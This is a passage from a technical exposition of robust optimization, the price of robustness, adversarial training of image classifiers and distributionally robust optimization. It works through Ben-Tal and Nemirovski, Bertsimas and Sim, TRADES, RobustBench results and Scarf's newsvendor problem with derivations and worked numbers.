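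For a box, each error satisfies $|\delta_j|\le r_j$. Each coefficient has two inequalities, $\delta_j\le r_j$ and $-\delta_j\le r_j$, whose multipliers must differ by $x_j$. The cheapest choice sets one of them to zero and the other to $|x_j|$, so the constraint becomes

$$\bar a\cdot x+\sum_j r_j|x_j|\le b$$

In Soyster's version, the plan has no negative entries, and the result is simply that every coefficient takes its largest possible value.

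For an ellipsoid, write $\delta=Pu$, where the matrix $P$ sets the shape and $u$ is any vector of Euclidean length at most $\Omega$. Then $\delta\cdot x=u\cdot(P^{T}x)$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the worst case is $\Omega$ times the length of $P^{T}x$:

$$\bar a\cdot x+\Omega\,\lVert P^{T}x\rVert_2\le b$$

The norm term is a safety margin whose size depends on the plan. The attack in the first section lowered the linear classifier's score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$ for the same reason.

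### Boxes, ellipsoids and chance

Suppose a plan has 100 jobs, each estimated to take an hour, give or take up to 0.1 hours. The box requires a margin of 10 hours, enough for every job to run late by the full amount. An ellipsoid with $P$ scaled to these ranges requires a margin of $\Omega\times\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=\Omega$ hours.

The choice of $\Omega$ depends on how small the chance of exceeding the margin needs to be. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that this chance is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. A margin of 5.3 hours therefore keeps it below one in a million. The box requires nearly twice that margin because it also covers the case where all the errors take their worst values at once, which will practically never happen.

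The ellipsoid need not contain any outcome that can occur. If every job is always exactly 0.1 hours early or late, each possible outcome has a $u$ of length 10, well over the limit of 5.3. The margin still works because random early and late errors mostly cancel. An opponent who knows the plan can make all 100 jobs late and overrun the margin by 4.7 hours. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore restrict this argument to errors that are known to be random and seldom extreme. The argument does not justify using a Euclidean ball in adversarial training, where the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the network.

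In the antenna problem the errors are random and independent, so the ellipsoid has a clear advantage. The table gives sidelobe levels; for cases with errors, it gives the range over 100 simulations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed both robust designs for errors of 0.1%.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
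| Box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |

Both robust designs still work when errors are 20 times larger than planned for, although the ellipsoidal design then violates the limits on the main response by up to 0.009.

A box also gives a planner no reason to diversify. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider 150 shares whose expected returns rise from 15% to 20%, with the risk rising faster. Maximizing the expected return puts all the money in the last share, which either loses 9% or gains 49%. With a box, the robust investor puts everything in the first share, which has the best worst case. With an ellipsoid of $\Omega=1.5$, the investor spreads the money equally over all 150 shares and expects about 17.5%. In 3,600 simulations this portfolio never earned less than 11%. The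 simulated returns were independent, but real shares often fall together, so these figures are too optimistic for an actual market.

How much performance a robust solution gives up varies widely between problems. For the antenna, the best guaranteed sidelobe level is more than three times the unattainable optimum. For the NETLIB problems, protection against errors of 0.1% always worsened the objective value by less than 1%. The 1998 paper by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describes a truss, a frame of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one load. A force a tenth as large, applied in an unexpected place, can raise the truss's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, to over 3,000 times its value under the design load. A robust design's compliance is only 0.24% higher under the design load and at most 1.003 times the original optimum under any of the small forces.

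Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggest that a robust solution can be only slightly worse than the optimum because practical problems often have many nearly optimal solutions. Ordinary software returns one on the edge of the region they form, where a slight change in the data can make it useless. Solving the robust counterpart gives one further inside. Where no such region exists, a robust solution has to sacrifice more of the objective value.

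### Which uncertainty sets keep the problem tractable

The derivation used a set with flat sides, but the same three steps work for curved sets with a more general form of duality. A conic quadratic constraint requires the Euclidean length of a vector to be at most some number, where both the vector and the number depend linearly on the variables, plus constants. A linear matrix inequality requires a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend on the variables in the same way, to have no negative eigenvalues. Programs with constraints of these two kinds are called conic quadratic and semidefinite, and fast algorithms exist for both. The theorem in the 2002 survey matches the description of the set to the type of program:

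| Description of the uncertainty set | Example | Robust counterpart of a linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear inequalities | Box | Linear program |
| Conic quadratic inequalities | Ellipsoid, or the part of a box inside an ellipsoid | Conic quadratic program |
| Linear matrix inequalities | Matrices of errors with a limited spectral norm | Semidefinite program |

The set must be bounded, and for the two curved types some point must satisfy all the inequalities strictly. The size of the new program is then polynomial in the sizes of the original program and the set's description. This result made robust optimization practical on a large scale. Planners still had to choose between the box, which keeps the program linear, and the ellipsoid, which gives less conservative solutions but makes the program nonlinear. Researchers later introduced budgeted sets, which limit the total error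 and keep the program linear.

The theorem applies to linear constraints. With a quadratic constraint, even checking whether one given plan is robust can be NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Take the constraint $\sum_j a_j^2x_j^2\le1$ and the plan in which every $x_j$ equals 1. The plan is robust if every $a$ in the uncertainty set has length at most 1. If the set is an upright box centred at the origin, this is easy to check because each coordinate can be maximized separately. The 1998 paper points out that the same check is NP-hard for slanted boxes. The point farthest from the origin is a corner, and in 50 dimensions a box has more than $10^{15}$ corners.

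In such cases, a planner can settle for a safe approximation, a tractable problem whose solutions are all robust but which may reject some robust plans. For convex quadratic constraints with slanted boxes, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a semidefinite program that rejects only plans that would fail if the errors were $\pi/2$ times as large, or about 57% larger. People seldom know the size of their errors that precisely, so the loss is usually tolerable.

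### Hard constraints, average losses and probabilities

Robust optimization grew out of problems in which a violated constraint means a collapsed bridge or a chemical plant that needs more of some ingredient than the previous stage produced. Adversarial training has no constraints of this kind. With $n$ training examples, its objective can be written as

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\le t_i\;\text{ for every }\delta\in S\text{ and every } i$$

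This looks like a robust counterpart, but the ceilings $t_i$ are variables. If the worst-case loss on some image can't be kept low, that image's ceiling rises and the average gets slightly worse. A hard constraint would require each loss to stay below a ceiling fixed in advance, such as $\log 2$ for the logistic loss, below which the image is classified correctly. The training problem would then have no solution if two images with different labels were close enough for the attacker to turn both into the same image. Averaging avoids this problem but gives no guarantee for any individual image.

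Stochastic programming, the older way of handling uncertain data, treats the data as random. In one common version, the planner requires each constraint to hold with a probability of, say, 99%. Ben-Tal and colleagues accept this approach when the data are random, the distribution is known, and a guarantee about frequency is meaningful to the person relying on it. An email provider that loses one message in a million can meet all three conditions. A person saves for a pension only once, so a 99% success rate across such funds is less reassuring. The true coefficients of PILOT4 are fixed but not known exactly, so it isn't clear what their distribution would be.

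Probability constraints are also hard to compute with. They often make the set of acceptable plans nonconvex, and even checking whether a plan satisfies them can be difficult when the permitted probability of failure is tiny.

These arguments come from the inventors of robust optimization, which has a corresponding weakness. A planner who cannot specify a distribution may find it just as hard to specify a set, and the basic robust counterpart gives no guarantee for data outside that set. The *Selected Topics* survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describes a remedy, the globalized robust counterpart, which requires the constraint to hold for data inside the set and limits the violation outside it to a fixed multiple of the distance from the set. Standard adversarial training has no comparable requirement for perturbations larger than $\varepsilon$.

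### Why the derivation fails for deep networks

Replacing the worst case with its dual requires strong duality, which for nonlinear constraints generally requires the worst case to be a concave maximization. *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, 2012) extends the method to any constraint $f(a,x)\le0$ where $f$ is concave in the uncertain data $a$ and the uncertainty set is convex and bounded. If $f$ is also convex in the plan $x$, the resulting problem is convex. Linear constraints meet both conditions on $f$, and they are the only ones that do when the error is added directly to the plan, because $f(x+a)$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $a$ only if $f$ is linear.

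A deep network's loss is generally not concave in the perturbation $\delta$, and its hidden layers rule out the shortcut that worked for logistic regression.

Without concavity, the dual still gives an upper bound, and Ben-Tal and colleagues note that any plan that satisfies the dual version is robust. But the bound may be useless. Suppose the adversary maximizes $\delta^2$ subject to $-1\le\delta\le1$. The true maximum is 1. Replacing the two constraints with multipliers $\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge0$ gives

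$$\max_\delta\;\left[\delta^2+\lambda_1(1-\delta)+\lambda_2(1+\delta)\right]=\infty$$

for any choice of multipliers, because the square eventually outgrows the linear terms. If we write the same interval as $\delta^2\le1$, a multiplier of 1 gives $\delta^2+(1-\delta^2)=1$, which is exact. For a nonconcave problem, then, the quality of the bound can depend on how one writes down the adversary's constraints. Researchers who later applied duality to ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute $\max(0,t)$, had to find formulations whose bounds were tight enough to be useful.

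## Uncertainty budgets and the price of robustness

A robust plan has to hold for data that may never occur, so it usually does worse on the planner's best-guess data than a plan made for those data alone. The price of robustness is this loss in the nominal objective, such as lower profit or higher cost. The term comes from *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001). Bertsimas and Sim wanted planners to be able to adjust the price, so their budgeted set lets planners choose how cautious to be while keeping the problem linear, as the box does.

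### A budget of Γ deviations

Suppose each coefficient $a_j$ in the constraint $a\cdot x\le b$ can differ from its best guess by up to $r_j$. Bertsimas and Sim guard against at most $\Gamma$ of them deviating. The plan needs a margin equal to the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $r_j|x_j|$. If these values are 5, 3, 2 and 1, then $\Gamma=2$ requires a margin of 8, compared with 11 for the full box. $\Gamma$ need not be a whole number; $\Gamma=2.5$ adds half of the third value, for a margin of 9.

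Finding the worst 20 of 100 coefficients might seem to require checking more than $10^{20}$ combinations. But the margin is also the optimal value of a small linear program, in which $z_j$ is the share of its range that coefficient $j$ uses:

$$\max_z\;\sum_j r_j|x_j|\,z_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma,\;\;0\le z_j\le1$$

Its dual is

$$\min_{\lambda,\,p\,\ge0}\;\Gamma\lambda+\sum_j p_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda+p_j\ge r_j|x_j|\;\text{ for every } j$$

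In the example, $\lambda=3$ and $p=(2,0,0,0)$ give $2\times3+2=8$, which matches the margin. A poorer choice, such as $\lambda=1$ and $p=(4,2,1,0)$, gives 9, which is still a valid ceiling. As with the box, the planner can drop the inner minimization and choose $\lambda$ and $p$ together with $x$, so the robust counterpart is again a linear program. Linearity is especially useful when some decisions must be whole numbers, because nonlinear constraints make such problems much harder to solve.

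### From a budget to a probability

What if more than $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate? Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the constraint fails with probability at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

To see why, let $\eta_j$ be the error in coefficient $j$ as a fraction of its range, with a positive sign when it hurts the plan. The margin already covers the $\Gamma$ largest terms in full, and every other term is at most as large as the smallest of these. It follows that the constraint can fail only if $\sum_j\gamma_j\eta_j\ge\Gamma$, for some weights $\gamma_j$ between 0 and 1. For any $\theta>0$, Markov's inequality gives

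$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\eta_j\ge\Gamma\Big)\;\le\; e^{-\theta\Gamma}\prod_j\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta\gamma_j\eta_j}\right]\;\le\; e^{n\theta^2/2-\theta\Gamma}$$

and setting $\theta=\Gamma/n$ gives the bound.

For 200 uncertain coefficients and a 1% risk, this requires $\Gamma=\sqrt{2\times200\times\ln100}\approx42.9$. A sharper bound in the same paper lowers the figure to 33.9, or 17% of the coefficients. This percentage falls as the number of coefficients $n$ grows, since independent errors tend to cancel. It is about 5% for 2,000 coefficients, but with five coefficients the planner needs full protection.

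In the earlier example of 100 jobs that may each run 0.1 hours late, $\Gamma=53$ gives the same 5.3-hour margin and the same guarantee as the ellipsoid. When the ranges differ, the ellipsoid can give the same guarantee with a smaller margin. For the values 5, 3, 2 and 1, $\Gamma=2$ requires a margin of 8, while the ellipsoid with the same probability bound requires 6.2.

Both guarantees require the errors to be independent, but one strike could delay all 100 jobs. When errors share causes, Bertsimas and Sim apply the budget to the causes instead of the coefficients.

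A more cautious uncertainty set can also be less sensitive to mistakes in the data. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues compares several robust portfolios of ten assets, based on 300 months of returns. On the original data, the budgeted set was typically the most conservative. When they altered each return at random by up to 2%, the budgeted set's trade-off between expected return and the risk of a loss hardly changed, while the other methods did noticeably worse.

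### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim tested the uncertainty budget on a loading problem with 200 items. The planner wants the most valuable cargo within a weight limit of 4,000, but each item's weight may be off by up to 10%. If the planner ignores these errors, the best cargo is worth 5,592.

| Budget Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.1 | 18% | 0.63% |
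| 25.5 | 4.2% | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 2.43% |
| Full box | 0 | 5.5% |

The planner can therefore reduce the risk to about one in 175 for less than a third of the price of complete protection.

They also returned to the 150 shares from the previous section, whose risk rises faster than their expected return. With $\Gamma=10$, the investor expects 17.8%, and the worst result in 10,000 simulations was a gain of 10.8%. For $\Gamma$ between about 17 and 41, the optimal portfolio doesn't change. It contains all 150 shares, with less money in the riskier ones, and has an expected return of 16.8%. Raising $\Gamma$ within this range lowers only the return that the investor can promise. The chance of falling short of that promise was 6% at $\Gamma=20$ and 0.07% at $\Gamma=40$. Above 41, the optimum switches to the safest share alone, which is also the box solution. This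 lowers the expected return by another 1.8 points and raises the worst simulated result by only 0.2 points.

The budget helps much less on PILOT4, the linear program whose optimal solution failed badly under small errors. Full protection against errors of 2% worsens the objective by 7.1%, and accepting a 2.3% risk of violation still worsens it by 6.9%. No constraint in this problem has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, which Bertsimas and Sim consider too few for the probabilistic approach to make much difference.

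The probability bound can also be needlessly loose, because $n$ counts every uncertain coefficient, including those the chosen plan does not use. Suppose a driver wants a route through a network of 1,000 roads with uncertain travel times, and any sensible route uses about 20 of them. For a 1% risk, the formula gives $\Gamma=96$, so the driver has to assume that every road on the route is as slow as possible. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, lets the budget depend on the number of items in the plan. For 20 roads, the budget falls to 13.6 with the same guarantee. Poss reports that the change reduced the price of robustness by 18% on average in loading problems. In two network problems, it cut the cost of the robust solution by anywhere from less than 1% to 40%.

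### Training a classifier against deleted features

The same mathematics appeared in machine learning a few years after Bertsimas and Sim's work. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers to withstand the loss of up to $K$ features from each input. Features can be lost, for example, when pixels in a camera die or spammers stop using a telltale word.

With label $y=\pm1$ and no constant term, the classifier is right when the score $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive. Setting feature $j$ to zero removes its contribution $y\,w_jx_j$ from the score, so the worst deletion of $K$ features removes the $K$ largest contributions. If the contributions are 5, 3, 2 and 1, deleting two features can lower the score from 11 to 3. If they are 9, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it can lower the score from 11 to 1. Training against deletion therefore favours classifiers that spread their weight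 over many features.

Globerson and Roweis replaced the sum of the $K$ largest contributions with its dual, which has the same form as Bertsimas and Sim's, with $K$ in place of $\Gamma$ and $y\,w_jx_j$ in place of $r_j|x_j|$. They then minimized the worst-case loss over the weights and dual variables together, as in robust optimization. They do not cite Bertsimas and Sim. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) later described their method in terms of robust optimization and associated it with the Hamming distance, which counts the entries in which two vectors differ.

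The adversary can treat each input differently, as in adversarial training, so finding the worst case splits into one small problem per input. An adversary that had to remove the same features from every input would be weaker, but the problem would be harder, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to solve it.

They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, with 50 training images per digit. As they randomly deleted more pixels from the test images, its error rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. They chose $K$ by trying several values on separate data with the same number of deletions. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best value was about 25. A $K$ smaller than the number of missing pixels makes sense because random deletions do less harm than the worst possible ones.

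### The accuracy that robust networks lose

In adversarial training, the counterpart to the price of robustness is a loss of clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss may be unavoidable, and they titled one section "On the Price of Adversarial Robustness".

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" gives an example in which one reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The average of the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each of them by just 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses their means, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

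Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this example any classifier with clean error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of at most $19\delta$. The attack makes an input whose reliable feature is right look like an unaltered input of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gives both the same answer, so it is right about the attacked input only if it is wrong about the unaltered one. Unaltered inputs with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of the data, so the classifier errs on at most a share $20\delta$ of them. It is therefore right about at most the same share of attacked inputs whose reliable feature is right. These make up 95% of the data, so they contribute at most $0.95\times20\delta=19\delta$ to robust accuracy. The remaining inputs can't raise the total above this, because errors on their look-alikes also count toward $\delta$. A classifier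 with 99% clean accuracy thus has at most 19% robust accuracy. Using only the reliable feature gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and more data would not remove the trade-off.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. In their example, inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$, with alternating labels. A classifier with no ordinary error has an error of 100% under attack, because an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

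Their training method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for the largest change that a perturbation can cause in the network's output. The user sets the penalty's weight, much as a planner sets $\Gamma$. Laurent El Ghaoui, whose group helped develop robust optimization in the 1990s, co-wrote the paper.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Both examples rely on classes that overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the max norm, while the usual perturbation radius is 0.031. After excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found a gap of at least three times the usual radius in all four datasets.

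Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalize poorly to new images. This is a good reply to the claim that the loss of accuracy is inherent in these datasets, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find the classifier. Measuring the distance to a class requires knowing every image that could belong to it, and a learner has only a sample.

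Other work also points to a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concluded that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize well, and stressed the importance of the amount of training data.

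Results on the public leaderboard RobustBench fit this explanation. RobustBench tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and with stronger attacks where researchers have found them. One small network trained with a million synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 56.7%. Another network with the same architecture, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 87.4% and 58.5%. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, though the training methods may differ in other ways.

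Clean and robust accuracy have also risen together over time. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, the TRADES network has 84.9% and 53.1%, and the leading entry, from 2024, has 93.7% and 73.7%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark and the average loss of clean accuracy among robust models that Bunzel matched to an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder sets of photographs, with 100 and 1,000 classes.

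| Benchmark | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | max norm, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | max norm, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | max norm, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The robust accuracies in the Euclidean and ImageNet rows may be slightly too high. The models in both rows use a technique called MeanSparse, and attacks adapted to it lowered the robust accuracy of a similar CIFAR-10 model from 75.3% to 73.1%. The average losses include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate what the best methods now lose.

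The loss also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, but it is much larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison.

Researchers also disagree on how to weigh the two accuracies. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks training methods by the average of the two, which weights them equally. Bunzel refuses to combine them, because any single score would hide part of the trade-off.

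### Choosing Γ and choosing ε

A planner can derive $\Gamma$ from an acceptable probability of failure. The usual values of $\varepsilon$ are mostly conventions that make results comparable, and no similar calculation supports them. RobustBench flags entries that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained and tested four ImageNet models at the customary 4/255. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, while Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as typical. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of perturbations depends on the application.

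Bertsimas and Sim's probability bound can't be used to choose $\varepsilon$, because an attacker's changes are neither independent nor symmetric. The max-norm ball is a full box, which would be far too conservative for random camera noise but suits an attacker who can change all the pixels together.

In robust optimization, every plan that satisfies the robust constraints also satisfies the ordinary ones, provided the uncertainty set contains the best-guess data, so robustness can never improve the nominal optimum. Adversarial training, however, can improve a network's clean accuracy on new images. Tsipras and colleagues found that it did so on handwritten digits when training images were scarce, and Bunzel found two robust models slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. A network's loss of clean accuracy therefore reflects both the demands of robustness and the imperfections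 of training.

A defender can still estimate how common attacks must be for robustness to be worth the lost accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose every attack uses the full 8/255 and always fools an ordinary network. The leading CIFAR-10 model then makes fewer errors than the leaderboard's ordinary network if attackers alter more than about 1.5% of inputs. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the threshold is about 15%. Against the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, the leading model's threshold is about 7%. This calculation takes $\varepsilon$ as given, so it can't show whether 8/255 is the right radius.

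## Worst cases over probability distributions

Bertsimas and Sim's probability bound requires independent, symmetric errors, while a box uses no probabilities at all. Planners often know something in between, such as the mean and spread of past demand. Distributionally robust optimization uses such partial knowledge. The planner collects all the probability distributions that fit it into an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ and minimizes the largest expected loss over that set:

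$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta,Z)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the decision and $Z$ is the uncertain data. If $\mathcal P$ contains only one distribution, this is stochastic programming. If it contains every distribution on an uncertainty set, the worst one puts all its probability on the most damaging point, and the problem becomes ordinary robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues describe the method as a blend of the two.

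### Scarf's stocking problem

Herbert Scarf published the pioneering example in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. In it, a newsvendor buys papers at cost $c$, sells them at price $p$ and cannot return unsold copies. The vendor chooses the order quantity $q$ before learning demand $D$, knowing only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

With the mean fixed, the expected profit depends on the distribution only through the expected shortfall, the average number of customers who find no paper left. The shortfall is half of $|D-q|+(D-q)$, and the average of $|D-q|$ is never more than the square root of the average of $(D-q)^2$. Therefore

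$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,D-q)\right]\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\right)$$

Except for small orders, some distribution of demand reaches this ceiling. Choosing $q$ to maximize the worst-case profit gives Scarf's rule:

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) points out that the vendor orders more than the mean demand exactly when the profit on a sold copy exceeds the loss on an unsold one. The one exception to the formula is that the vendor should order nothing if the margin $(p-c)/p$ is below $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, as Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) note in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*.

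Suppose a newspaper costs 2 and sells for 10, and demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 40. The rule gives an order of $100+20\times(2-0.5)=130$. Among all distributions with that mean and standard deviation, the worst for this order has a demand of 80 with probability 0.8 and 180 with probability 0.2, which gives an expected profit of 640. If demand is in fact normal, the best order is 134, with an expected profit of 688, and ordering 130 instead reduces that profit by less than 0.1%. If the newspaper costs 9, the margin of 10% is below the threshold of 13.8%, and the vendor should order none.

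Critics object that nobody expects demand to take just two values. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters more than the distribution behind it. They show that Scarf's order is also optimal for a single, smoother distribution, a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom and its lower end cut off. This distribution's upper tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, so the rule calls for large orders when margins are high, to avoid running out. At a cost of 0.10 and a price of 10, a vendor following the rule orders 297 papers, while one who assumes normal demand orders 193. The extra hundred or so papers are mostly waste if the vendor can rule out extreme surges in demand. But in their experiments, mixing even a little heavy-tailed demand into an exponential or lognormal distribution was enough to make the robust order better than the one designed for the original distribution.

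### A classifier that knows only means and covariances

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) applied the same idea to classification in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*. Their minimax probability machine uses only the mean and covariance matrix of each class. It finds the linear boundary $a\cdot z=b$ with the highest guaranteed accuracy on both classes, for any distributions with those means and covariances.

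A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality provides the guarantee. A random quantity exceeds its mean by $\kappa$ standard deviations or more with probability at most $1/(1+\kappa^2)$, and some distribution attains this limit. A boundary that lies $\kappa$ standard deviations from both class means therefore has an accuracy of at least

$$1-\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}=\frac{\kappa^2}{1+\kappa^2}$$

Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means and $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ the covariance matrices. Along the direction $a$, the standard deviations are $\sqrt{a^T\Sigma_xa}$ and $\sqrt{a^T\Sigma_ya}$, and $\kappa$ times their sum has to fit into the gap $a\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)$ between the means. Scaling $a$ so that the gap equals 1 leaves the problem

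$$\min_a\;\sqrt{a^T\Sigma_xa}+\sqrt{a^T\Sigma_ya}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)=1$$

and the best $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the minimum. This is a conic quadratic program, so it is tractable.

With a single feature, let the classes have means 0 and 6 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The boundary goes at 2, which is two standard deviations from each mean, and the guaranteed accuracy is 80%. The first class reaches this worst case if 20% of its members lie at 2 and the rest at −0.5. If both classes are normal, the best boundary is still 2, but its accuracy is 97.7%.

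An earlier conference paper, *Minimax Probability Machine*, compared guaranteed with actual accuracy on five datasets. For the linear version, the guarantee was 84.4% on breast cancer data, and test accuracy was 97.2%. On diabetes data, the guarantee was 31.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and test accuracy was 73.8%. Test accuracy was comparable with that of support vector machines. The guarantee holds for the true means and covariances, but Lanckriet and colleagues had only estimates, and they left the effect of estimation errors as an open question.

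### What each ambiguity set lets an adversary do

Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by moments stays large however much data the planner collects. Later researchers therefore built ambiguity sets from all distributions within an adjustable radius of a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the data. These sets depend on how distance between distributions is measured. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the main distance measures in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* by what each allows an adversary to do.

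When a divergence limits how far the distribution can change, the adversary reweights the samples. If sample $i$ of $n$ gets weight $w_i$ instead of $1/n$, the divergence is $\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(nw_i)$, where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The adversary can make a rare case common, but it cannot add a case that is missing from the data.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As with robust tests, an adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can replace up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples with points any distance away. This resembles Huber's contamination, but Blanchet and colleagues treat robust statistics as a min-min problem because in that setting the data are corrupted before the decision is made.

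A Wasserstein distance takes account of how far the probability moves. Think of one distribution as a pile of sand and of the other as a hole to fill. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand goes from each place $z$ to each place $z'$, and the distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\min_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\left[d(z,z')^p\right]\right)^{1/p}$$

For $p=1$, this is the average distance the sand travels under the best plan. In the limit $p=\infty$, it is the smallest distance $r$ for which some plan moves no sand farther than $r$.

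Suppose four past deliveries arrived 0, 1, 2 and 3 days late, no delivery can be more than 10 days late, and the loss is the number of days late. The average loss is 1.5.

| Ambiguity set around the data | A worst distribution | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same mean and variance | any member of the set | 1.5 |
| Divergence with $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$, radius 0.2 | weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 2.0 |
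| Total variation, radius 0.25 | the punctual delivery comes 10 days late | 4.0 |
| Wasserstein of order 1, radius 0.5 | one delivery takes 2 days longer | 2.0 |
| Wasserstein of order ∞, radius 0.5 | every delivery takes half a day longer | 2.0 |

For a small radius, the worst-case loss over a divergence set is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. In the table, the worst case is $1.5+\sqrt{0.2\times1.25}=2$. Such sets can protect a minority group on which a model does badly, because the adversary will give that group more weight. They do not protect against adversarial examples, because a perturbed image is not among the training images.

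Wasserstein sets do contain perturbed images, but the worst-case loss depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. For the linear classifier and logistic loss of the first section, the worst case over an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the average loss plus $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. The penalty on large weights is now outside the loss, as is usual in statistics. In that section's small example, a budget of 0.1 per input raised the loss to 0.74. If the budget applies only on average, the adversary can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 1.14 by moving a tiny share of the data very far.

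Statisticians often shrink the radius as the sample grows because they want to guard against an unrepresentative sample, but an attacker's budget does not shrink when the defender collects more data.

### Perturbed inputs as a ball of distributions

The worst-case training objective is also a distributionally robust problem, over a Wasserstein ball of order ∞, although its adversary is written as moving individual inputs rather than choosing a distribution.

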